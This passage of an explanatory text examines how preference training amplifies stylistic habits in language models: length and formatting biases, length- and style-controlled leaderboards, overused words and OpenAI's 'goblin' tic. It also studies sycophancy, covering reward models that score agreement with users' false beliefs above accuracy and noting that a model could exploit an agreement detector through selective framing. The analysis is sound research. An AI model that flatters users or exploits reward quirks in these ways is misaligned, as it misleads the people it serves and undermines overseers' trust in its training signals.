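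Answers got longer in all three cases. To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they compared the average reward before and after RLHF, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. If RLHF had only made answers longer, the reward would have risen overall but not within the bins.

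They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula for length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

Regardless of content, an answer of exactly the target length $L$ earns a reward of 1, and one half as long earns 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of language models, simulating human raters, then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

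| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer, before and after RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins over SFT, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Wins over SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

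The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but also one of the least reliable, because RLHF lengthened the answers so much that few length bins held answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share of the gain left at equal length was still only 15%.

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The last row of the table indicates that training for length also improved the text in some way besides making it longer. For WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. RLCD showed the same pattern. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding answers with repetition, so the model learned to add description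 instead. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% for WebGPT and 51% for RLCD but hardly changed for Stack.

The experiment shows that training with these reward models achieved little that training toward a length target couldn't have. Readers may still have benefited, since a longer answer may explain more. Gains also don't always require longer answers. For Stack, balancing the comparisons by length produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. It would be a mistake to apply the 2% to current models, because the published reports on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 don't repeat the binning, and those models' gains in mathematics show that DPO changed more than an approval score.

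The bias toward longer answers began in the reward models. Raters chose the longer answer in only 56% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for similar preferences in formatting. For each formatting feature, they made 200 pairs of answers by removing only that feature from answers that had it, for example by turning bold text into plain text. They then asked judges to choose between the two versions.

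GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, with emojis in 87%, with a link in 87% and with a list in 76%. Reward models varied more. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists, while FsfairX favored responses with bold text and those without emojis.

Removing bold text leaves every word the same, but deleting a link also takes away content.

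Zhang and colleagues report that people share several of these preferences, but their evidence is weaker because they counted features in existing votes rather than showing people the edited pairs. Winning answers in Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Winning answers may be longer because they are better, and people mostly preferred the shorter version in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs.

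A reward model can learn to prefer lists or bold text from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a collection of comparisons, then trained a reward model that was almost neutral about lists, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the new reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained against such reward models used more bold text and lists, especially when the reward model kept grading their new answers during training.

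Formatting can also change which models rank highest. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models twice, first with an ordinary reward model and then with one corrected for bold text and lists. The correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first and Llama 3 70B from second to fifth.

The AlpacaEval scores of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 already include a correction for length, so longer answers probably don't explain their gains of 21 to 28 points. But AlpacaEval doesn't correct for formatting, and its usual judge is a version of GPT-4. We don't know how much of the gain comes from bold text and lists.

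### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues designed the correction for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). In AlpacaEval, the tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo judges which answer to each prompt is better. The correction estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

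The first step is to fit a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}} \right)$$

The $\theta$ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The function $\tanh$ flattens large values, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as 0.995. The weight $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affected the model's chances of winning. The last term accounts for prompts, $x$, on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

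The second step is to set the length term to zero, keep everything else as fitted, and average the predictions over all the prompts. The result is the length-controlled win rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by changing one sentence in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt to ask for answers that were either as concise or as detailed as possible. The model's raw win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus, which wrote shorter answers than the baseline, rose from 29.0% to 40.4% after the correction. Open models trained with RLHF dropped the most places in the ranking.

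Developers still rely on this measure. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses it as the main score and reports the raw score beside it. After ordinary DPO, the correction modestly raises the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, from 39.5% to 41.8%, and modestly lowers that of a Gemma model with 9 billion, from 70.4% to 66.9%. The correction can also affect which training data look best. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's choices did poorly on AlpacaEval, and the suggested reason is that its answers were about 200 characters longer, which the correction penalized.

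### How the Arena corrects for style

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models by people's votes. A visitor sends a prompt to two unnamed models and votes for the better answer, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns the votes into a score for each model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that founded the site, added *style control*: extra terms in the regression for the length of the answers and for their headers, lists and bold text. Its general form is:

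$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big( \theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k z_k \Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. Each $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in one style feature, on a standard scale, and $\beta_k$ is the weight voters appear to give that feature. All the models share these weights, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length weight for each model.

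Suppose model M wins 67% of its votes against model N, which is a lead of 0.7. Its answers are typically one unit longer than N's and contain one more unit of lists. The regression compares votes from many pairs of models, including those in which the answers had a similar style, and estimates a weight of 0.4 for length and 0.1 for lists.

1. Style contributes $0.4 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.5$ to M's lead.
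2. The difference in strength is what remains, $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$.
3. With equal style, M's predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

M's advantage shrinks from 122 points to 35 on a scale like chess ratings, where a lead of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

Arena reports that when it corrected its rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

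### Llama 4 Maverick and later changes

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it second overall. But the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version had been customized for human preference. They also published more than 2,000 of the version's head-to-head comparisons with other models, in which many of its answers were long, effusive and full of emojis. When the released version joined the leaderboard a few days later, it ranked about 32nd.

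Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so the four features it covered explained little of the gap between the two versions. Tone could account for much of the rest, because a regression without a term for tone includes its effect in the estimate of the model's strength. The experimental version may also have given better answers, and the rankings aren't enough to separate these explanations.

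Meta's choice of which version to test also matters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that some companies ran undisclosed private tests of several versions on the Arena and reported only selected scores. If five equally good versions are tested, one will score highest by chance, and publishing only that score exaggerates how good the version is, even with style control.

The Arena has since added *sentiment control*, which also corrects for the number of emojis and for sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. During 2025 the site made the style-controlled ranking its default. Other leaderboards now control for style too, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. Chen, Chiang and Li acknowledge in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) that the Arena's analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to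 be better.

### When the style is itself useful

Style control corrects for style that only sways voters, but it may also remove some of the real gain in helpfulness. Manning's *Style and information*, a textbook chapter on RLHF, points out that style is often intertwined with information, so some of it may help voters.

Model M wins 67% of votes before the correction and 55% after it. Two groups of voters could cast exactly the same votes for different reasons. In the first group, M's lists and longer explanations help people find and understand what they need, so they vote for M. In the second, the same features make M look thorough, and people vote for it even though they understand no more than they would have from N.

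The regression returns the same weights, 0.4 and 0.1, and the same 55% for both groups. The correction from 67% to 55% removes 12 points of real benefit in the first group and 12 points of inflation in the second. More votes would make the weights more precise but wouldn't reveal which group had cast them.

To correct for length, Dubois and colleagues treat it as a *mediator*, meaning that the choice of model affects the judge's choice partly through length. The corrected score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Whether that is the right comparison depends on whether the extra length helped the reader.

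The same ambiguity affects reward models, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). When they penalized length in training, a small Llama model's answers got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

The regression can also attribute to length an effect that has another cause. To show this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won 3.7% of comparisons. A simple version of the correction attributed the losses to shortness rather than poor quality and raised the score to 25.9%. Constraining the length weight reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The same error could occur in ordinary use if a model writes more on subjects it is better at,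 because the regression would attribute the higher quality of those answers to their length.

Correcting for length raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and the Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than people did. It doesn't show that people were wrong to favour them, because the Arena's ranking in early 2024 had no style control and so included whatever weight voters gave to length.

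Each style weight is also an average over very different prompts. Numbering is useful in instructions for changing a tyre but decorative in a list of the benefits of exercise. If voters reward it equally in both, a single weight for lists will remove the credit for useful numbering along with the credit for decorative numbering.

If the weights are accurate and the listed features are partly useful, M's real advantage is between 55% and 67%. It could fall outside that range because M may also win votes through flattery, which the regression doesn't account for, or because the length term may include some of the effect of M's knowledge. Votes alone can't narrow the range. Researchers would have to give readers both versions of an answer and measure how well they understood each one or how quickly they could use it.

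## How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

GPT-4 Turbo's preference for bold text was easy to detect because it chose the bold version in nine pairs out of ten. People's preferences among words are much weaker. Someone comparing two paragraphs may choose the one with "underscore" instead of "show" only slightly more than half the time, yet some finished models use "underscore" many times as often as people do. Raters' slight preferences could explain this if training amplifies them.

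### Stock words and a 52.4% preference

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the origin of words that language models use unusually often. They took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chat assistants were common, and had two versions of Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continue the first half of each. One was the base model and the other was Instruct, the finished assistant. "Underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 124.9 times in Instruct's. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119.2, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

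The exact increases are unreliable for the rarest words, because a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words. "Radar" is also high on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct's text stayed on that subject.

The Instruct model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, and they ran an experiment to test whether people prefer the suspect words.

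The researchers had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They discarded versions shorter than 90 words or longer than 110, and any that contained "delve" or another of 21 well-known "AI words". They scored each remaining version by how much more often Instruct used its words than the base model did. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a high-scoring version with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

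Companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, 90% of them in Africa. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 participants: 11 who completed too few items, 158 who failed checks hidden in the text, and 18 who repeatedly answered too fast. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants preferred the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time. The exclusions made the data cleaner, but they may have removed the people most like hurried commercial raters, who Juzek and Ward suspect may use certain words as a sign of quality.

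The evidence for this preference is weaker than it first appears. A chi-square test gives p < 0.01, but it treats the ratings as independent, although about 213 people judged the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and it gave the same 52.4%. Its z value of 33.2 tests whether the preference differs from 0% rather than from 50%. That z value implies a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, meaning no preference.

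Preferences also varied between words. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of ratings, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. This word had the largest increase from the base model to Instruct, so in the most extreme example, participants' preferences were the opposite of what the increase would suggest. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to participants, though they hadn't planned this comparison and want more data. They also acknowledge that other features, such as sentence structure, may have varied along with the words.

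Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had already run a smaller experiment with 201 participants in India. ChatGPT rewrote abstracts in pairs, one version with at least three words typical of ChatGPT and one with none. The 607 ratings showed no significant preference overall. In half of the pairs, the version with the typical words had "delve" in its first sentence, and about 58% of ratings favoured the plain version. In the other pairs, about 52% favoured the version with the typical words, which is well within chance. Forcing the words in may have made some abstracts worse, since a word like "surpasses" is inaccurate if the paper doesn't report that one thing surpasses another. The participants may also have known by then that "delve" was associated with ChatGPT.

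Neither experiment explains why raters might like these words. In a collection of texts from different English-speaking countries, Juzek and Ward found no support for a popular theory that the words are common in the raters' own varieties of English.

### How training multiplies a preference

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

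Training to this optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for any other model $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

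The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second subtracts a divergence that is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no other model does as well.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this solution to work out how any feature of the answers changes. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the frequency of the feature is the average of $g$ under the new probabilities, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$. Subtracting the starting frequency gives

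$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that have it tend to have larger weights, $e^{r/\beta}$, than those that don't. Raters don't have to care about the feature itself. If playful answers score well and also mention animals more often, training will increase mentions of animals.

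The covariance can also be written as $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $p$ is the feature's starting frequency and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of answers with and without it. The product $p(1-p)$ is zero if the model always or never uses the feature, so the optimal model can't have a habit that the starting model completely lacks.

### From 1% of answers to 55%

Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of a model's answers to every prompt. Raters choose an answer with the phrase 52.4% of the time over an otherwise equal answer without it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this preference into a reward gap:

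$$\Delta = \log\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

Answers with the phrase then have weights $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as large as they would have without it. If $p'$ is the frequency of the phrase after training,

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

The starting odds are 1 to 99, or 0.0101.

1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$. The odds become 0.026, and the phrase appears in 2.6% of answers.
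2. At $\beta = 0.02$, the multiplier is $e^{4.8} \approx 122$. The odds become 1.23, and the phrase appears in 55% of answers.

The raters' preference is the same in both cases, and only $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, differs. Going from 1% to 55% raises the expected reward by 0.052. At $\beta = 0.02$, the KL penalty for that change is 0.037, which is less than the gain in reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be 0.19, so the rate in the best model rises only to 2.6%.

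The result also depends heavily on the strength of the preference. This table applies the same formula to other values, including Juzek and Ward's figures for pairs with "nuanced" (46.6%) and without it (54.5%).

| Choices favouring the phrase | Reward gap | Frequency at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.6% | −0.136 | 0.3% | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| 51% | 0.040 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
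| 52.4% | 0.096 | 2.6% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 54.5% | 0.180 | 5.8% | 27% | 99% |

All but the lowest of these preferences lie within the 95% interval from the experiment. At $\beta = 0.02$, their effects range from a phrase that remains uncommon to one that appears in almost every answer. The calculation shows that a slight preference can create a strong habit, but it can't predict how common a particular word will become.

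The same calculation can give the preference needed to explain a known increase in a word's frequency. "Underscore" was about 29 times as common in Llama Instruct as in the base model. At $\beta = 0.02$, a preference of 51.7% would explain that increase, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would take 58%. Juzek and Ward measured a preference of only 52.4%, and their texts differed in many suspect words at once. If $\beta$ was closer to 0.1, something else must have contributed, such as another stage of training or a reward model that exaggerated the raters' preference.

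### What the calculation assumes

The example assumes that the phrase adds 0.096 to the reward of every answer that contains it, and that before training it appears in 1% of the answers to each prompt. If the phrase appeared in every answer to one prompt in a hundred and nowhere else, its overall frequency would still be 1%. But $p(1-p)$ would be zero on each prompt, so training to the optimum wouldn't change how often the phrase appears.

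The example also assumes that the reward model copies the raters' preference exactly. A real one may exaggerate it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest, or miss it, especially if the comparisons are few or noisy. The scale of the reward matters too, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

Finally, real training may not reach the optimum, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and a network can't adjust the probability of each answer independently. When there is no KL penalty, as in the final stage of Olmo 3's training, the formula sets no limit on how far a preference can be amplified, so the outcome depends on when and how training stops.

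More data won't necessarily remove a slight preference, because random errors tend to cancel as judgments accumulate but a shift in one direction remains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which raters under psychological strain make a fifth of the judgments. Strain raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall preference from 50% to 53%, a reward gap of 0.12. The role of strain is a hypothesis, and the paper has no measurements of it, but the same arithmetic applies to any taste that a minority of raters share.

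### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues developed the covariance formula to explain why preference training can make a model agree with users' mistakes. Here, $g$ is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief. When training is light, $\beta$ is large and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the change in agreement is roughly the covariance of $g$ and $r$, divided by $\beta$. Light training therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

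If the reward model fits the raters' preferences exactly, that condition holds when the following average is positive:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model.

This average can be negative even if raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreeing answers is 0.09 lower than for corrections. The conversion of 52.4% into a gap of 0.096 could be wrong for the same reason, since it is exact only if the preference is equally strong in every pair.

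Heavier training can reverse the direction of change. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake half the time, and all its agreeing answers score 1. Nine in ten of its corrections score 0, but one in ten is very clear and scores 3. At $\beta = 2$, training raises agreement to 55%, because agreement has the higher average score. At $\beta = 0.5$, it lowers agreement to 15%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best corrections.

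Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement over accuracy, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken suggestion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to agree received a higher average reward than those written to be accurate.

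The researchers then tested whether this difference predicts a model's behaviour. They had another model write several answers to each prompt and selected the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less likely to agree on the other prompts. A version of the same model trained with PPO also agreed with mistakes more often than the SFT version.

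The same reward model measured the initial difference and selected the answers, so the match between the two results isn't surprising. The experiment mainly shows that the difference carries over to answers from another model. It also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that answers written under instructions to agree may have been more encouraging or assertive, and that they didn't control for length or sentiment. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which isn't a factual mistake.

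They also derive the smallest correction that would prevent agreement from increasing. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If every agreeing answer has the same advantage $\Delta$, then $\lambda = \Delta$, and the correction removes exactly what the bias added. For the stock phrase, $\lambda$ would be 0.096 at any $\beta$. Among all models that agree with false beliefs no more than the starting model does, the corrected model is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary RLHF. The correction keeps agreement at its starting level but doesn't lower it further, and it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the answers that correct the user.

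Shapira and colleagues proved this result but didn't test the correction in training. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they also derived a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. Either version needs a program that detects agreement reliably. A model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by supporting a belief through selective framing without explicitly endorsing it.

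### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit from a training reward to the finished model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to check for those words too. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. For a rare word, the formula for the optimum gives a 175% rise when the reward gap is about equal to $\beta$.

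The numbers didn't seem especially alarming at the time. Then GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions described a playful, wise mentor who doesn't take itself too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

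Playful instructions alone could have produced some of these mentions, so OpenAI also looked at the training. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't contain those words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The answers also differed in other ways, so the reward may have been responding to a playful tone that often came with the creatures. By the covariance formula, mentions of creatures would increase either way.

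The habit also spread to prompts that the Nerdy reward never covered. OpenAI tracked mentions during training on prompts with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both groups, even though the reward applied only to prompts with the instructions. The formula for the optimum can't explain this because it treats every prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one can change the answers to others.

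In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, each time with one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question). When the system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other system prompts. With some more distinctive prompts, it stayed mostly with the prompt used in training.

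Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal state from its default. For the goblin habit and three other behaviours, the larger this distance, the less the behaviour tended to spread to other prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. They also changed the distance directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they then trained the goblin habit under that prompt, the gap in goblin mentions between the playful prompt and other prompts was 51.3 percentage points, compared with 61.9 without the earlier step. These models learned the habit by imitating examples, so the results support OpenAI's explanation but don't reproduce its training with a reward.

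OpenAI found that the habit could also return when developers reuse answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. GPT-5.5's SFT data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. After further checks, OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

Training a new model on an earlier model's outputs can weaken the protection that a KL penalty provides. In the worked example, a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ kept the stock phrase at 2.6% because training started from a model that used it in 1% of answers. If developers train the next model to imitate those outputs, that model starts at 2.6%, and the same reward and penalty raise the rate to 6.5%. Three more rounds raise it to 15%, 32% and 55%. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.02$. This assumes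 that each model copies the previous one's rate exactly, and mixing in other text could slow the growth.

Published writing may create a similar but slower loop. Juzek and Ward found that the frequency of "delves" in PubMed abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, and they expect such text to become training data for later models.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered training data that contained the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction also banned gremlins,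 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For users who liked the creatures, OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction.

OpenAI had evidence about the cause that outside researchers usually can't get. Juzek and Ward could compare a base model with a finished assistant, but they couldn't inspect the rewards or track the words through training. OpenAI identified a reward that favoured the words, saw their use increase during training, and found them in the next model's data. OpenAI doesn't report a controlled comparison between models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, so it can't say exactly how much of the increase that reward caused.

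The reward was for a particular personality rather than general helpfulness. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the reward came from people's comparisons, another model's grades or something else, so the case may not involve preference training in the strict sense. OpenAI also doesn't report testing whether removing the reward made ChatGPT less helpful.

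## Which stage of training changes the style

Outside researchers can usually compare only a base model with the finished assistant. A difference in style between the two could come from supervised fine-tuning, preference training, safety training or reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It could also come from the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the reply.

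### Grammar and vocabulary before and after

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the models' text with what the human author had written next, using 66 features of grammar and rhetoric from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber.

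GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("evading Show's heavy blows") 5.3 times as often as the human authors, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. The assistant versions of Llama 3 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. Classifiers typically told an assistant's text from a person's with 93–98% accuracy, but a simpler type of classifier was only about 75% accurate on text from the Llama base models.

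The noun-heavy style mostly appeared after pretraining. Reinhart and colleagues attribute it to "instruction tuning", their term for everything the companies did to turn a base model into an assistant. They say they can't narrow it down further because the companies haven't documented the process. Some of the differences have little to do with prose style. For example, the smaller Llama assistant used the word "continuation" 52 times as often as people did, partly because it tended to begin with "Here is the continuation of the text".

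*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds less variety of grammar and vocabulary in newer assistants such as GPT-4o than in older base models such as Falcon. The models also have different makers and learned from different text, so the comparison can't show whether any one stage of training caused the difference.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as the last model in its tests that had not learned from text written by earlier language models. Later base models may therefore already have some of the assistants' style, and comparing one with its own assistant would then understate what assistant training adds. This contamination can't have been overwhelming, though, because the base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall in the benchmark's comparison with human writing.

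### What AI detectors flag

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, compared how the original author, a base model and the corresponding assistant continued the same human-written opening. The openings came from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. To keep length from affecting the result, they used only model texts within 20% of the length of the human continuation. They also excluded incoherent base-model texts.

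They then ran the texts through commercial and open-source AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote both sets, the detectors must be responding to something more specific than machine authorship.

Anand and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on detectors. For each word in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears in a huge collection of public text from before 2023. In news articles, these runs averaged 11.7 words for the human authors, 7.8 for the base models and 5.3 for the assistants. The human figure is inflated because the collection includes some of the sources of the articles and essays. This doesn't affect the gap between base models and assistants, which appeared in all five kinds of text.

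The two models in each pair received different prompts, however. The base model continued the opening of the article, while the assistant got a chat message asking for a news article, with a summary of the story and a sentence or two to begin with. Anand and colleagues checked how much this mattered by giving three assistants the base model's prompt. The assistants' texts were still flagged more often than the base models', by 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. The prompt therefore explains part of the difference in some models, but training explains much of it in all three.

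A detector's result is a crude measure of style. It shows that two sets of texts are easy to tell apart, but not which words or constructions distinguish them or whether readers mind the difference.

### Four pairs with no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that training a model as an assistant does not cause the "AI voice". The study counts 24 features, including headers, bullet points, "delve into" and semicolons, in 1,000 texts from each model. It divides each feature's frequency in those texts by its frequency in a large collection of mostly human text, then averages the 24 ratios. A model that used each feature as often as the collection does would score 1.

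| Pair | Base model | Assistant | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
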